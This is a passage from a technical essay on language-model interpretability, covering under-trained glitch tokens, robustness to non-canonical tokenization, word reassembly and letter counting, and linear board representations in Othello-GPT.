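For perpendicular directions, $d$ is about $1.41r$. An untrained token at the average is $r$ away from each ordinary token. It is therefore closer to a given token than any ordinary token with $\cos\theta$ below 0.5, which can include fairly closely related tokens. Points that are the nearest neighbours of very many others are called hubs, and they are a common problem in high-dimensional spaces.

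Lists based on dot products with the output table can have a different problem. Training pushes the output vectors of unused tokens away from typical hidden states, so these tokens should usually get low scores. But if a researcher reads out a direction that points away from the typical hidden state, many unused tokens can get high scores at once. The list might look like a strange but coherent concept, even though its tokens have only their lack of training in common.

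Miyashita's word lists may be an example. He finds the main directions (singular vectors) of each model's output table and lists the tokens that score highest on each. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the top lists consists of fragments of English printed with the long "s", which printers stopped using around 1800. Its 20 tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on many old books and that these had a dominant effect on the table.

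But under-trained tokens also have similar output vectors, since training pushes them in the same direction. The tokenizer's data could have contained many old books even if the model later saw few of these fragments. Land and Bartolo's detector could help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone runs it, the list is better evidence of what was in the tokenizer's data than of what the model learned. Researchers can guard against this problem by removing under-trained tokens before listing a vector's neighbours, and by reporting how many they removed.

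Interpretations of individual glitch tokens need similar care. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* suggests that GPT-3 represented ␣Leilan, a character from Puzzle & Dragons, as a lunar goddess and protector of the Earth. It also describes completions for ␣petertodd, the username of a Bitcoin developer, that were full of gods and super-beings. Alternatively, a poorly trained vector may give the model little usable information, so the model fills in whatever fits the prompt. Before OpenAI patched ChatGPT, its poems about ␣petertodd were often about ChatGPT itself, and its poems about ␣Mechdragon were about "I" or AI in general. Similar results for unrelated names point more to a general failure than to a hidden concept behind each name.

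The model did not treat these tokens as simply missing, though. When the researchers left the name out of the prompt, ChatGPT instead asked for clarification or wrote poems about emptiness. Some completions also reflected real knowledge, since those for ␣petertodd often mentioned Bitcoin. Both explanations can therefore be partly right for the same token. One way to separate them is to give the model the same name in other tokens, for example by removing the leading space. If the goddess still appears, she probably comes from what the model learned about the name; otherwise, the token's vector is the more likely source.

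## The same text split into different tokens

GlitchPatch re-splits only the tokens that a model handles badly. Researchers can also re-split ordinary text, which directly tests how much the segmentation matters because the split changes while the string and the model's weights stay the same. When Singh and Strouse put commas into numbers, by contrast, they changed the text as well.

Take the word "cats", which many vocabularies have as a single token:

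| Segmentation | Positions | Token vector at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | cats |
| ca / ts | 2 | ts |
| c / a / t / s | 4 | s |

In the second row, the hidden state above "ts" starts with no information about "ca", so attention has to bring it over. Information can't flow from "ts" back to "ca", so the state above "ca" is the same whether the word is "cats" or "cable". If the model ever represents the whole word in a single hidden state, that state has to be at the last piece or later. Splitting the word also shifts everything after it by one or three positions.

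A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ segmentations, since each gap between characters can either have a cut or not. If the vocabulary contains all the pieces, "cats" has eight segmentations and a ten-letter word has 512. A segmentation picked at random from those 512 has 5.5 pieces on average, so random segmentations are very different from the ones used in training.

### How much accuracy models keep

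*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks. Each model received the text in its canonical segmentation, in a finer random segmentation, and as single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran six tasks in 27 languages and averaged over five random samples. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept.

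| Model | Tasks | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

Most of these numbers are surprisingly high for models trained almost entirely on canonical text, but they are inflated because a model that guesses also keeps part of its score. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 61.8% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 87% of its score, but only 56% of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing. On ARC-Easy, where most questions have four options, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above guessing.

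Llama-3.1-8B appears in both halves of the table and did much worse in the multilingual test. The tasks differ too, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. This is surprising, because text in those languages is already closer to single characters. They found the same pattern in an English science benchmark, where the model was more likely to fail after re-splitting on questions with more tokens per word, even after accounting for whether it had answered them correctly before. The tokenizer itself may not be the cause, since rare words take more tokens and a model that has learned a word poorly may need the familiar split to recognise it.

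The two studies disagree about which tasks are affected most. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their accuracy on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, and suggested that a model benefits from its own correctly tokenized output as it writes. Ghosh and Jyothi report larger losses on short answers, but their single-character results for Gemma show the opposite, with losses of 16–18% on short-answer tasks and 19–27% on multiple choice. It's probably safest not to draw a general rule from these results.

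A non-canonical split can even improve accuracy. Splitting text into single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right description for a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%, and grouping digits from the right nearly doubled its accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic.

### Base models and the difference between reading and writing

All the models in the table were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them to answer requests. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, seem to do far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama instructions split into single characters, at most 31.7% of the words in the replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning.

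But the base models still recognised the words. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time when asked to repeat a re-split word and correct any typos, and the instruction-tuned version succeeded 92.0% of the time. Neither was good at telling a re-split word from a real misspelling, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% when given two options.

Zheng and colleagues infer that both the base and instruction-tuned models identify the word but treat its odd tokens as bad spelling. The base model continues in the same style and produces more bad spelling, whereas the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the request is written. Their fine-tuning experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model support this. After training with a template that separated the instruction from the reply, 78.6% of the model's words were on the list, compared with 7.0% after training without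 the template. A researcher who used only the generated text as the readout would have wrongly concluded that base models can't understand re-split words.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked at hidden states directly. They took programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, re-split the prompts, and recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt in OLMo-2-7B. For segmentation $\mu$ at layer $\ell$, the displacement from the canonical state is

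$$x_\ell^{\mu} = h_\ell^{\mu} - h_\ell^{0}.$$

The length of the average displacement and the variance around it, measured at many points during pretraining, both shrank considerably but did not reach zero. In the final layer, however, the average displacement grew.

That exception calls for caution because the "final layer" here differs from the one before it only by an RMSNorm step, so the growth reflects a change of scale rather than further computation. The gains might have grown, for example, or the hidden states might have become shorter. Shorter hidden states might also explain part of the apparent convergence in the earlier layers. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses a safer measure, scaling every hidden state to length 1 before taking distances. Jain and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they added typos to the prompts, so the model may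 have become less sensitive to small changes in general.

To test behaviour, they sampled $k$ segmentations of a prompt, generated one answer from each by always taking the most probable token, and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. This score rose gradually during pretraining and jumped with supervised fine-tuning, as did the score for ordinary random sampling from the canonical prompt. Because one right answer out of $k$ is enough, the score reveals little about how reliable a typical segmentation is. But some problems were solved only with re-split prompts, so the remaining differences in hidden states sometimes affect the answer.

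### How models put words back together

Models probably cope with odd splits by assembling the pieces into something like a word in their early layers. They need this ability anyway, since ordinary tokenizers split many words. For example, Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into ␣n, ort, he and astern, none of which is related to the word's meaning.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama-2-7B has as single tokens, split them into two to five pieces, and examined the hidden state above the last piece. They then looked for the vocabulary entry whose input vector $e_v$ best matched that state:

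$$\hat{v}_\ell = \arg\max_v\, \langle e_v, h_\ell\rangle.$$

This is the logit lens with the input table in place of $W_U$, which is for predicting the next word. Kaplan and colleagues made the switch because they wanted to find the word the model had just read. For "ca / ts", they checked whether the state above "ts" was closest to "cats". The right word came first for more than 80% of the split words at around layer 15 of 32, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When they misspelled words instead of splitting them, the best layer gave the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

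A word with no token of its own can't appear in any such list, so for those words they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt. They asked the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state in place of the word. Llama-2-7B wrote out the whole word 64% of the time when given states from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the whole word.

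Attention and the MLPs both seem to help assemble the pieces of a word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, then this attention drops by up to 90%. After that, the MLPs add a vector that resembles the whole word. To test the MLPs' role, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, and removed them. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

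That result is partly guaranteed, because the researchers used the same readout to choose what to remove and to measure the damage. Their test with country names doesn't have this problem. They split each country's name and asked for its capital, which the model got right 88% of the time (95% with the names intact). Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country lowered it to 41%. So the model appears to use the assembled word when it looks up a fact.

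As a model forms a representation of a whole word, the word's individual tokens become harder to identify from the hidden states. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within the first several layers.

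Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and take it as a sign that the model has an implicit vocabulary of words and names. They tried to list that vocabulary by scoring token sequences by the size of the drop. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they got about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. The drop is much more convincing as an average effect than as a test of whether the model treats a particular string as a unit. "Erasure" may also be too strong a word, since the information could have moved to a direction these probes do not use.

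Single letters are a harder case, because the model has to combine more pieces. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions in single characters and counted a canonical token as recovered if it appeared among the top five matches at any position. They again matched hidden states against the input table. On ARC-Easy, they found:

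| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 |

Recovery doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because if it did, Qwen would have lost the most, and it didn't. Within a single model family, though, the larger models recovered more words in early layers and lost less accuracy.

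Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the recovered words by erasing each canonical token's direction from the hidden states at its letters' positions. Erasing from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy a lot, and starting later reduced it much less. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them caused most of the loss of accuracy. Removing the many words that became recoverable later had little effect. A high recovery score in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model's accuracy still depends on the word there.

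However, the researchers found the words with the input table but erased directions from the output table in this test. Gemma-2 uses the same table for both, so the mismatch doesn't affect it. Qwen2.5-7B has separate tables, and a token's input and output vectors tend to be almost perpendicular, so the test may have removed something other than what the researchers had detected.

They also blocked attention between letters of the same token. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models. In a separate test, they blocked it from a chosen layer through the last, and accuracy fell much more when the block started early than when it started late. As defined, the block also stops each letter from attending to itself, which could account for some of these drops. Still, the result fits well with what Kaplan and colleagues saw in the attention weights.

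### When a claim about a token becomes a claim about a word

Interpretability papers often describe what a model represents "at" a token. Suppose someone finds a feature that is active above "ing" in layer 15. If the text was "eat / ing", the feature may have nothing to do with the suffix. For Llama-2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues' experiments give a rough timetable for the last piece of a word:

| Layers | Evidence at the last piece |
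|---|---|
| 1–3 | Strong attention to the earlier pieces |
| 2–6 | Real words become distinguishable from shuffled pieces |
| 5–7 | The model can repeat many multi-token words from this one state |
| 8–15 | The state increasingly matches the input vector of the whole word |
| After about 20 | Both kinds of evidence for the word weaken |

The second row comes from a classifier that distinguished real words from nonsense words made of the same kinds of pieces. At layer 13, it reached 89% accuracy on the final piece. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last piece, as expected if the model combines the pieces into a word only after processing the last one.

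The layer where the change appears varies across experiments and models. Patchscopes finds words around layer 5, while the input-table lens finds them around layer 15. This gap has at least two possible causes. The experiments used different words, and a hidden state could contain enough information for the model to repeat a word well before the state resembles that word's input vector. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-9B recovered most words very early, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered some early and most of the rest in its middle and late layers.

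A reasonable rule for models like Llama-2-7B is to treat findings from the first two or three layers as claims about tokens, and findings from the middle layers at a word's last token as claims about the word. At the word's earlier tokens, no layer can represent the complete word unless the context makes it predictable. A quick check is to split the word into different tokens and look for the same feature at the last one. If the feature is still there, it belongs to the word. If it disappears, it may depend on the particular token, although the model might also have failed to combine the new tokens into the word.

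### Counting letters

Language models have been notoriously bad at questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that they have no access to letters. This is true of the input, because GPT-4 receives "ism" as token 2191, and that number doesn't indicate which letters the token contains.

Training can still put spelling information into a token's vector. Zheng and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Kaushal and Mahowald and by Itzhak and Levy, which found that token vectors contain a good deal of information about letters, especially in larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models learn spelling because it gives them a general way to connect forms of a word that share no tokens. For example, GPT-2 has "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

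In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models encode the correct letter count but fail to use it. They gave Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the model had to give it as the next token. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

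Linear probes did far better on the same hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, they predicted how many times a letter occurred in a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, they predicted the count for the whole word with over 80% accuracy. Their accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model answers, but still well above the model's own. The test words did not appear in the probes' training data, so the probes hadn't simply memorised the answers. Word length may have helped, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter, but length alone is unlikely to give accuracies this high.

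This also bears on token erasure. At the end of a word, Feucht and colleagues' probes can no longer identify its individual tokens, yet Datta and colleagues' probes can still predict how many letters it has. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible if the hidden state has switched from representing separate tokens to representing the whole word, including its spelling.

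The second half of Datta and colleagues' argument is that late layers suppress the correct count. They applied the logit lens at each layer and tracked

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

The gap widened in the last layers, by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B's. They attribute most of this widening to the final MLP and, in Qwen, also to the final attention heads.

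This measure can't establish suppression by itself. The researchers computed it only for questions that the model got wrong, so the gap must be positive at the end. Suppose the correct answer is 2 and the model says 1. At an early layer, the lens might give each digit a probability of 1%, for a gap of zero. If the final probabilities are 60% for 1 and 30% for 2, the gap has grown to 30 points, yet the correct answer has become thirty times more likely. Evidence of suppression would be a correct answer whose probability is ahead, or at least rising, and then falls.

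Activation patching gives somewhat better evidence. Copying in the state of one late attention head from a prompt with the right answer weakened Qwen2.5-3B's preference for that answer. But this is one head in one model, and no head stood out as the one carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. The probes are strong evidence that the count is present in early layers. It is much less clear whether later layers actively suppress it or just fail to use it.

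Splitting the same text into different tokens can test whether models miscount letters only because they can't see the letters inside a token. If so, they should count well when each letter is its own token. In Zheng and colleagues' test, using single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's counting accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, but it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. (The starting accuracy is much higher than in Datta and colleagues' test, presumably because the words and prompts were different.) On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter editing, all three of Zheng and colleagues' models did worse with single characters, though this may be because the instructions were also split into single characters.

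Visible letters seem to matter much more during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained some models on bytes, which for English text are single characters, and others on ordinary subword tokens. Here are some of the CUTE scores for the models with 1 billion parameters:

| Task | Subword model, real words | Subword model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
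|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 68.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Insert a letter | 23.2% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Swap two letters | 9.6% | 73.1% | 99.6% |

So the subword model can swap letters, but mostly not in real words. A tokenizer has few long entries that match a random string, so it splits the string into short pieces, and the model receives something close to single letters. The random strings may also have been shorter. But Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a similar case in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. Many tokenizers have no entries longer than a byte for Amharic, and models with almost no training in the language score near 100% on letter-editing tasks in Amharic.

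The tokenizer is to blame, as is usually claimed, but saying the model "can't see" the letters is misleading because the spelling is available inside the model. A subword model lacks training in processing common words letter by letter, and splitting a word after training doesn't make up for this.

### Models trained with different tokenizers

Re-splitting can only show how a model handles unfamiliar input. To find out whether a different tokenizer leads to different mechanisms, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their tokenizer and compare them internally.

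*TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that have the same architecture, training data and initial weights but different tokenizers. A token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same vector in each model. So far, researchers have mainly used such collections to compare performance. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) examined three such collections and found that no property of a tokenizer reliably predicted how well its model would do across tasks and languages.

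Even performance is difficult to compare. The usual loss is an average per token, which is unfair when one tokenizer makes fewer tokens than another, so many researchers divide by the number of bytes instead. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this isn't neutral either. An untrained model that gives all $V$ vocabulary entries the same probability has a loss of

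$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V.$$

A model that assigns equal probability to every vocabulary entry scores 8 bits per byte if it has 256 entries and one token per byte. With 65,536 entries and one token for every four bytes, it scores 16/4 = 4 bits per byte, which looks twice as good even though the model has learned nothing. Among 85 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, bits per byte was only weakly related to task scores, and the strongest correlation across four benchmarks was −0.30.

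Wang and colleagues compared the internals of a byte model and a subword model. They first had the 1-billion-parameter byte model copy phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, its attention concentrated near the ends of the original words, and several consecutive letters attended to the same position. The test used only ten phrases, but the result closely resembles what Kaplan and colleagues found in Llama-2, where the representation of a word forms at its last token. If it holds up, models assemble words at their ends even when they have never received a whole word as a token.

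They then averaged the hidden states within short spans of text and ran some of the later layers on the averages alone, which made the sequence about four times shorter. When they did this in layers 21 to 27 of 28, the byte model did nearly as well as before. The subword model got much worse for almost every set of layers they tried. Wang and colleagues conclude that this robustness is specific to byte models.

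I don't think the comparison supports that yet, because a fourfold reduction averages over different amounts of text in the two models. A subword token covers about four bytes, so averaging four bytes covers roughly one token of text, while averaging four tokens blends several words. A fairer test would match the spans by length in bytes. The byte model also had a different training schedule, extra embeddings for groups of neighbouring bytes, and wider convolutions.

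Edman and Fraser's experiments help show which parts of a model matter for handling letters. Some byte models save computation by working on whole words in most of their layers. A 12-layer model with ten such layers scored 0% on letter editing, even after training only on those tasks. Letting attention in the ten layers work on bytes raised the score to 64.0%, while letting the MLPs do so instead raised it to only 1.4%. A model that worked on bytes throughout scored 94.0%, and a subword model scored 35.5%. At least in models this small, then, handling letters depends mainly on attention between individual letters.

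Developers can also move a trained model to a new tokenizer. Bolmo, a byte model made from the subword model OLMo, scored 78.6% on CUTE, compared with 72.9% for the original. Edman and Fraser's small models did far better after training on letter tasks alone, so byte input alone is clearly not enough. Bolmo may still work much as OLMo does, but the scores can't establish that. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) trains the model so that its attention layers give similar outputs with the new tokenizer as with the old one. Similar internals in such a model would result from the training objective, so they wouldn't be evidence that mechanisms naturally survive a change of tokenizer.

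Apart from Fu and colleagues' work on small addition models, no published study seems to compare the circuits of language models that differ only in their tokenizers. A good first step would be to repeat Kaplan and colleagues' layer-by-layer test on the TokSuite models, using words that some tokenizers keep whole and others split.

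## Board positions in a model trained on Othello

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Changing only the labels that researchers trained their probes to predict overturned the claim that the model represents the board nonlinearly. The model, its input and its hidden states stayed the same, whereas re-splitting a text changes the model's input.

### A model trained only on moves

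In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and a player who cannot do this passes. Every trapped disc changes colour, so one move can change squares far from the new disc, and a disc can change colour many times.

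Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves. The model has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The token vectors start out random, so nothing in the encoding indicates that C4 is next to B4. The tokens also don't indicate which player made each move. Whether a move's place in the list is odd or even usually identifies the player, but passes break this pattern, and the list doesn't mark them.

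The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data.

Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves, which had reached 7.1% by move 58.

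### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong. A nonlinear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the layer where it did best. On an untrained network, both kinds got at least 25% of squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

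A nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, not the model, computed the board position. The probe's failure on the untrained network counts against this, but an intervention is a better test.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They then adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

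$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{probe}(h), B')}{\partial h}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They made this edit at the last move, from the fourth layer onwards. They then compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the new board, and counted both wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model was clearly using something the probe had found to predict legal moves.

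### Mine, yours or empty

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that seemed to change its meaning every turn. It responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse colors on even moves. If the discs are instead labeled relative to the player whose turn it is, the neuron always responds to an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2.

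Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later repeated the comparison on the same released model. The table shows each study's accuracy at its best layer:

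| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |

Garg trained the probes on far fewer examples, about 4,700 positions per square. This lowered the nonlinear probe's accuracy much more than that of the linear probe trained on the new labels, which suggests that the nonlinear probe has something extra to learn.

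The relabelling also made the interventions simpler. Instead of running gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues used the probe's direction for the desired label as a steering vector at every layer. The average number of errors was as low as with the older method, or lower:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent with nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
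| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

### Why the labels matter

Take a square with a disc on it. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white, and let $\tau$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is "mine" when the two match, so the new label is the product $m = c\tau$:

| Player to move | Disc | $\tau$ | $c$ | $m = c\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
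| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Because $\tau^2 = 1$, it is also true that $c = m\tau$. Suppose the model stores both $m$ and $\tau$ linearly, so that $m = w^\top h$ and $\tau = v^\top h$. Then the colour is

$$c = (w^\top h)(v^\top h),$$

which is quadratic in the hidden state. No weighted sum of $m$ and $\tau$ can reproduce it. To see why, suppose a score $am + b\tau + d$ were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows of the table would require

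$$a + b + d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + d > 0,$$

and adding these gives $d > 0$. The two white rows would require

$$-a + b + d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + d < 0,$$

which gives $d < 0$. Both can't be true.

A small nonlinear probe has no such difficulty. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, two hidden units are enough for each square:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + \tau) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - \tau) - 1.$$

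Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probes had learned something like this. In an experiment that fits the explanation well, he trained linear probes on only the odd moves or only the even ones, and they predicted the black and white labels almost perfectly. Within each set $\tau$ is constant, so $c$ is just $m$ or $-m$. A probe trained on one set also worked reasonably well on the other once he reversed its answers.

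The algebra also explains the linear probes' low scores. A linear probe can identify empty squares, which are empty under both labellings and make up about 47% of squares over a game. A probe that got all of these right and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73.5%, close to the 74.5% and 75.0% in the table and to the 73.3% that Li and colleagues' linear probes scored on an untrained network. Garg found that a classifier could do better without hidden states. It got 80% of the black, white and empty labels right from a record of who placed each disc and when, which left out all flips. A classifier given the same kind of record got 81% of the mine, yours and empty labels right, well below the linear probe's 98.6%.

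Whether a hidden state represents something linearly therefore depends on the label chosen. If the model had stored $c$ linearly, linear probes for black and white would have worked, and "mine" would have been the product. The failure of linear probes on some number embeddings also concerned particular labels. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics, in which a neuron whose value is the square of a distance represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly.

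The relabelling refuted the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear. Li and colleagues' two main findings still hold, since the board can be decoded from the hidden states and editing its representation there changes the predicted moves. Their nonlinear interventions had worked nearly as well as the linear ones, even though they relied on a more complicated description than necessary.

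### Is "mine" the model's own variable?

A successful edit at one position can't show whether the model represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". When black is about to move, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black, so the two descriptions can only be distinguished by comparing turns. Nanda and colleagues' direction for "mine" worked for both players, whereas a direction for black would have had the opposite of the intended effect whenever white was about to move.

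The attention patterns provide separate evidence, because some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Storing "mine" and "yours" is also efficient, because legal moves depend on them in the same way on every turn, while a model that stored black and white would need a version of each rule for each player. Together, these points make a good case that "mine or yours" is closer to the variable the model uses than "black or white".

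More than one description of the model's board representation can work well. An ordinary linear probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that instead learns one set of vectors for squares, another for their states, and a map that combines the two. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and its edits left almost no errors. Nearby squares tended to have similar vectors, more so than in control experiments. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself uses separate vectors for squares and states. Two descriptions can support equally good edits, so a successful edit can't establish that the model computes in either form.

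The model may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct set of legal moves from an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Looser definitions of a correct board gave a similar result. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in this half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model combines the board with simpler shortcuts, which become more useful as the board fills up.

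### Other models, rules and tokens

Several groups have reproduced the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear board representations in smaller models, and showed that editing certain layers about halfway through the network changed the predicted moves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and achieved near-perfect edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Bart, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board. All seven are transformers, although T5 and Bart have a separate encoder.

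In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes the trapped discs. Linear probes successfully classified squares as mine, yours or empty in both variants.

Another experiment changed the encoding directly by training one model on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated at first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

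Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to hidden states from all layers. They ran the model on new games of ordinary Othello and applied the rotation to its hidden states partway through. At every layer except the last, the model then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly. Changing the tokens had therefore changed the coordinates of the board representation but kept its layout. Each move was still a single token, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a tokenizer split moves into pieces.

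The training games matter as well. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues' probes had also done worse on the championship model, where even nonlinear probes had an error rate of at least 9.4%.

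*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models use the board in new tasks. It fine-tunes each model on a small set of random outputs and checks whether the model's answers on new sequences follow the structure of the board. Models that played legal moves nearly 100% of the time did not use the board in this way. This is evidence against a general-purpose understanding of Othello, but it doesn't conflict with the probes and edits, which concern the model's original task.

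### A board built from local rules

A model can represent the whole board without a general procedure for updating it. A person would update the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this for a full game, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

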